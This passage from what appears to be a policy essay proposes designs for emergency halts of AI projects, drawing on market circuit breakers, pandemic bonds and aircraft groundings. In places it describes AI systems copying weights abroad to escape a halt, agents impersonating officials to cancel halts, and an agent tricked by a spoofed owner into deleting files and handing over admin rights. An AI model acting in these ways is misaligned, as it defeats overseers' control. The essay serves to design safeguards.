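The 7 percent halt fired on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, as investors reacted to COVID-19. Trading resumed on schedule each time, and the index never reached the 13 percent limit. Before that, market-wide halts had interrupted trading on only one day, in 1997, under older rules. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the March halts had worked as intended and had calmed the market without doing harm. That is plausible, but the group included the organizations that run the halts, and nobody can know how the market would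 have behaved on those days without them. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 4, 2016, a 5 percent move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day and again on January 7, when the market closed after less than 15 minutes of actual trading. Regulators suspended the mechanism that evening.

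The limits were too close to ordinary movements, since the index had fallen by more than 5 percent on several days in 2015. They were also too close to each other. After the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day, so they hurried to sell. The regulator acknowledged this "magnet effect" when it withdrew the rule, but denied that the breaker was the main reason for the crash.

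An AI project that sees a limit approaching might rush in the same way, by finishing a training run early or copying its weights to another country. Designers can reduce this incentive by making the first response mild and blocking outgoing data as soon as that response begins. They should also give somebody the power to withdraw a bad trigger quickly, as the Chinese regulator did.

Stock market halts differ from AI halts in several ways. A stock index is an exact number that updates continuously, and everybody agrees on how to calculate it, while no such number exists for the danger of an AI project. Investors may react to the trigger, but the index's value can't be hidden. A market halt also stops all participants for the same few minutes, whereas after an AI halt, rivals abroad would keep working and any escaped copies of the AI would keep running.

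### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how a trigger can fire too late when its designers try too hard to prevent false alarms. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged $105 million of similar contracts to raise emergency money for poor countries. Investors received high interest, but if an outbreak met conditions written in advance, some or all of their money would go to the affected countries.

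For a coronavirus, the conditions included a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak, at least 250 deaths in eligible countries and at least 20 deaths in a second country. The number of cases also had to be growing fast enough. The bank counted the COVID-19 outbreak from December 31, 2019, so the waiting period ended in late March. In early April, the firm that did the calculations found that the growth condition still wasn't met. On April 17 it confirmed that all the conditions were met, and the bank then allocated about $196 million to 64 countries.

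The payment came 108 days after the official start of the outbreak and 78 days after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, when the world already had more than two million confirmed cases. If AI capability doubles every four months, it would nearly double during a 108-day delay.

The bonds also paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. It killed more than 2,200 people, but too few of them died in any second country to trigger a payout. A separate cash fund in the same program provided some money.

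Each condition was reasonable by itself. The wait gave officials time to collect data, and the second-country rule kept the bonds from paying for a local outbreak. But each added condition made the trigger more likely to miss a real emergency. If an emergency had a 90 percent chance of meeting each of four independent conditions, it would have only a 66 percent chance of meeting all four. The investors, who would lose money if the trigger fired, also had to accept its terms. AI developers lobbying over a trigger will have a similar interest in strict conditions, and governments should expect them to call each one a safeguard against error.

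A false alarm was arguably less harmful with these bonds than it would be with an AI trigger. A mistaken payment would have cost investors a fixed sum and helped poor countries anyway, whereas a needless AI halt would stop somebody's work. This makes the bonds' strictness harder to defend. The data were also easier to obtain than they would be for AI, since governments reported deaths to the World Health Organization every day, while no one publishes a daily count of AI systems that have resisted their operators.

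### Safeguards and the time they cost

Several safeguards can reduce the damage from a false alarm without adding weeks to the response. The times below are suggestions for a halt at one site.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Delay in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Staged measures | A full shutdown on weak evidence | Up to an hour, if two milder stages last 30 minutes each |
| Human veto window | An obvious error by the trigger | 30 minutes or less |
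| Automatic expiry after 72 hours | A mistaken halt that nobody bothers to lift | None at the start, but the halt may end too soon |
| Restart rules | A hasty restart, or an endless halt | None |
| Compensation | Ruin for a company that did nothing wrong | None, if officials pay afterward |
| Drills and trial runs | Equipment or people failing on the day | None, but months of preparation |

A staged cutoff should start with the measures that are easiest to reverse. Officials might block the site's outgoing connections, then stop training, then stop everything. If the system controls physical equipment, human operators would take over during the first stage. If the evidence is already strong, officials should be able to go straight to the last stage.

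*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* applies the same principle to the people who can order a halt. Any worried member of staff could start a brief pause through a single contact person, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. This fits the threshold formula, because C grows with the length of the halt, and the evidence required should grow with it.

A veto window lets a person cancel an automatic halt before it takes full effect. OpenAI already plans 30 minutes for staff to check automated alerts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the person cancels 80 percent of false alarms but also wrongly cancels 10 percent of real ones. With a single signal, detection then falls to 81 percent, and 45 percent of the remaining alarms are real. Requiring a second independent signal instead would, in theory, give the same detection rate with no waiting,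 and 77 percent of alarms would be real. But a person may recognize an innocent cause that the designers did not anticipate.

The project could copy its weights abroad in 30 minutes, so the system should block outgoing data when the veto window opens. If nobody answers, the halt should proceed. The veto should also carry a digital signature, because an agent or an intruder could impersonate the official who cancels halts. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

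Automatic expiry keeps a mistaken halt from continuing through neglect. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, the environmental regulator's emergency orders last up to 60 days. A halt that starts without a human decision should have a much shorter limit, perhaps 72 hours, and end then unless an official extends it and gives reasons. A deadlock would therefore end the halt, whereas under the Iranian snapback a deadlock restores sanctions. The clock should stop if the developer refuses to let inspectors in, because otherwise the developer could end a halt by stalling.

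Letting a halt expire is more dangerous when the AI system is hostile. Gruetzemacher warns that if officials lift the restrictions before removing the threat, they will be roughly back where they started. He suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. Similarly, when a halt expires, the system could run on only a few chips, with no internet connection, until inspectors finish. The developer would still lose money, but customers uninvolved in the incident could move to another model in the meantime.

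Restart rules state what has to happen before normal work resumes. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a good example. After the second of two fatal crashes, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, and European and American regulators followed over the next two days, before investigators had established the cause. The American regulator lifted its ban on November 18, 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. The 20-month halt cost Boeing heavily, but the company knew what kind of proof would end it.

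AI rules have nothing comparable. Perez surveyed 40 instruments that govern AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found none with a complete account of when a stopped system may resume. A simple restart rule would require the developer to explain what caused the stop, fix it, and have someone else test the fix. The centralized-project proposal adds a safety case, a written argument with evidence that restarting would not create intolerable risks. These requirements need not slow the initial stop, because officials can write them beforehand and apply them while the system is off.

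Restart rules should also cover the state in which a stopped system is kept. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes applied. Firefighters put out a fire in the locomotive and shut it down, which cut off the air supply to the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people. Before treating an AI project as fully stopped, inspectors would need to find the agent's scheduled tasks, cancel its credentials and secure its weights.

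Compensation for false alarms would spread their cost more fairly, but the Kill Switch draft provides none. With the earlier figures, a two-day false alarm at a 50,000-chip site costs $6 million in lost rent. If 20 such sites each had a 5 percent yearly chance of a false alarm, a fund would pay out about $6 million a year on average, or $300,000 per site. Compensation would give companies less reason to fight a trigger or hide a warning. Payments should fall somewhat short of the full loss, so that nobody profits from a halt, and a company that caused the alarm by breaking the rules should get nothing. Paying from an agency's own budget might make its officials hesitate to order a halt, so the money should come from elsewhere. Losses to hospitals and other customers would be much larger and harder to prove.

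Drills are scarce even for ordinary business systems. ITPro reports that Kiteworks, which sells data security software, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent of their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks benefits from alarming results, but the figure exceeded its own forecast of 60 percent.

Before letting a trigger cut off supplies, regulators could measure its error rates in a trial mode that sends alerts but stops nothing. If 20 sites ran it for three years without a false alarm, regulators could be 95 percent confident that the yearly false-alarm rate per site was below 5 percent. The trigger would have to succeed in 29 surprise drills in a row to show, with the same confidence, that it detects more than 90 percent of simulated emergencies. Testers would have to tamper with one of the signals in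 some drills, because otherwise the drills would measure performance only against AI systems that don't try to hide.
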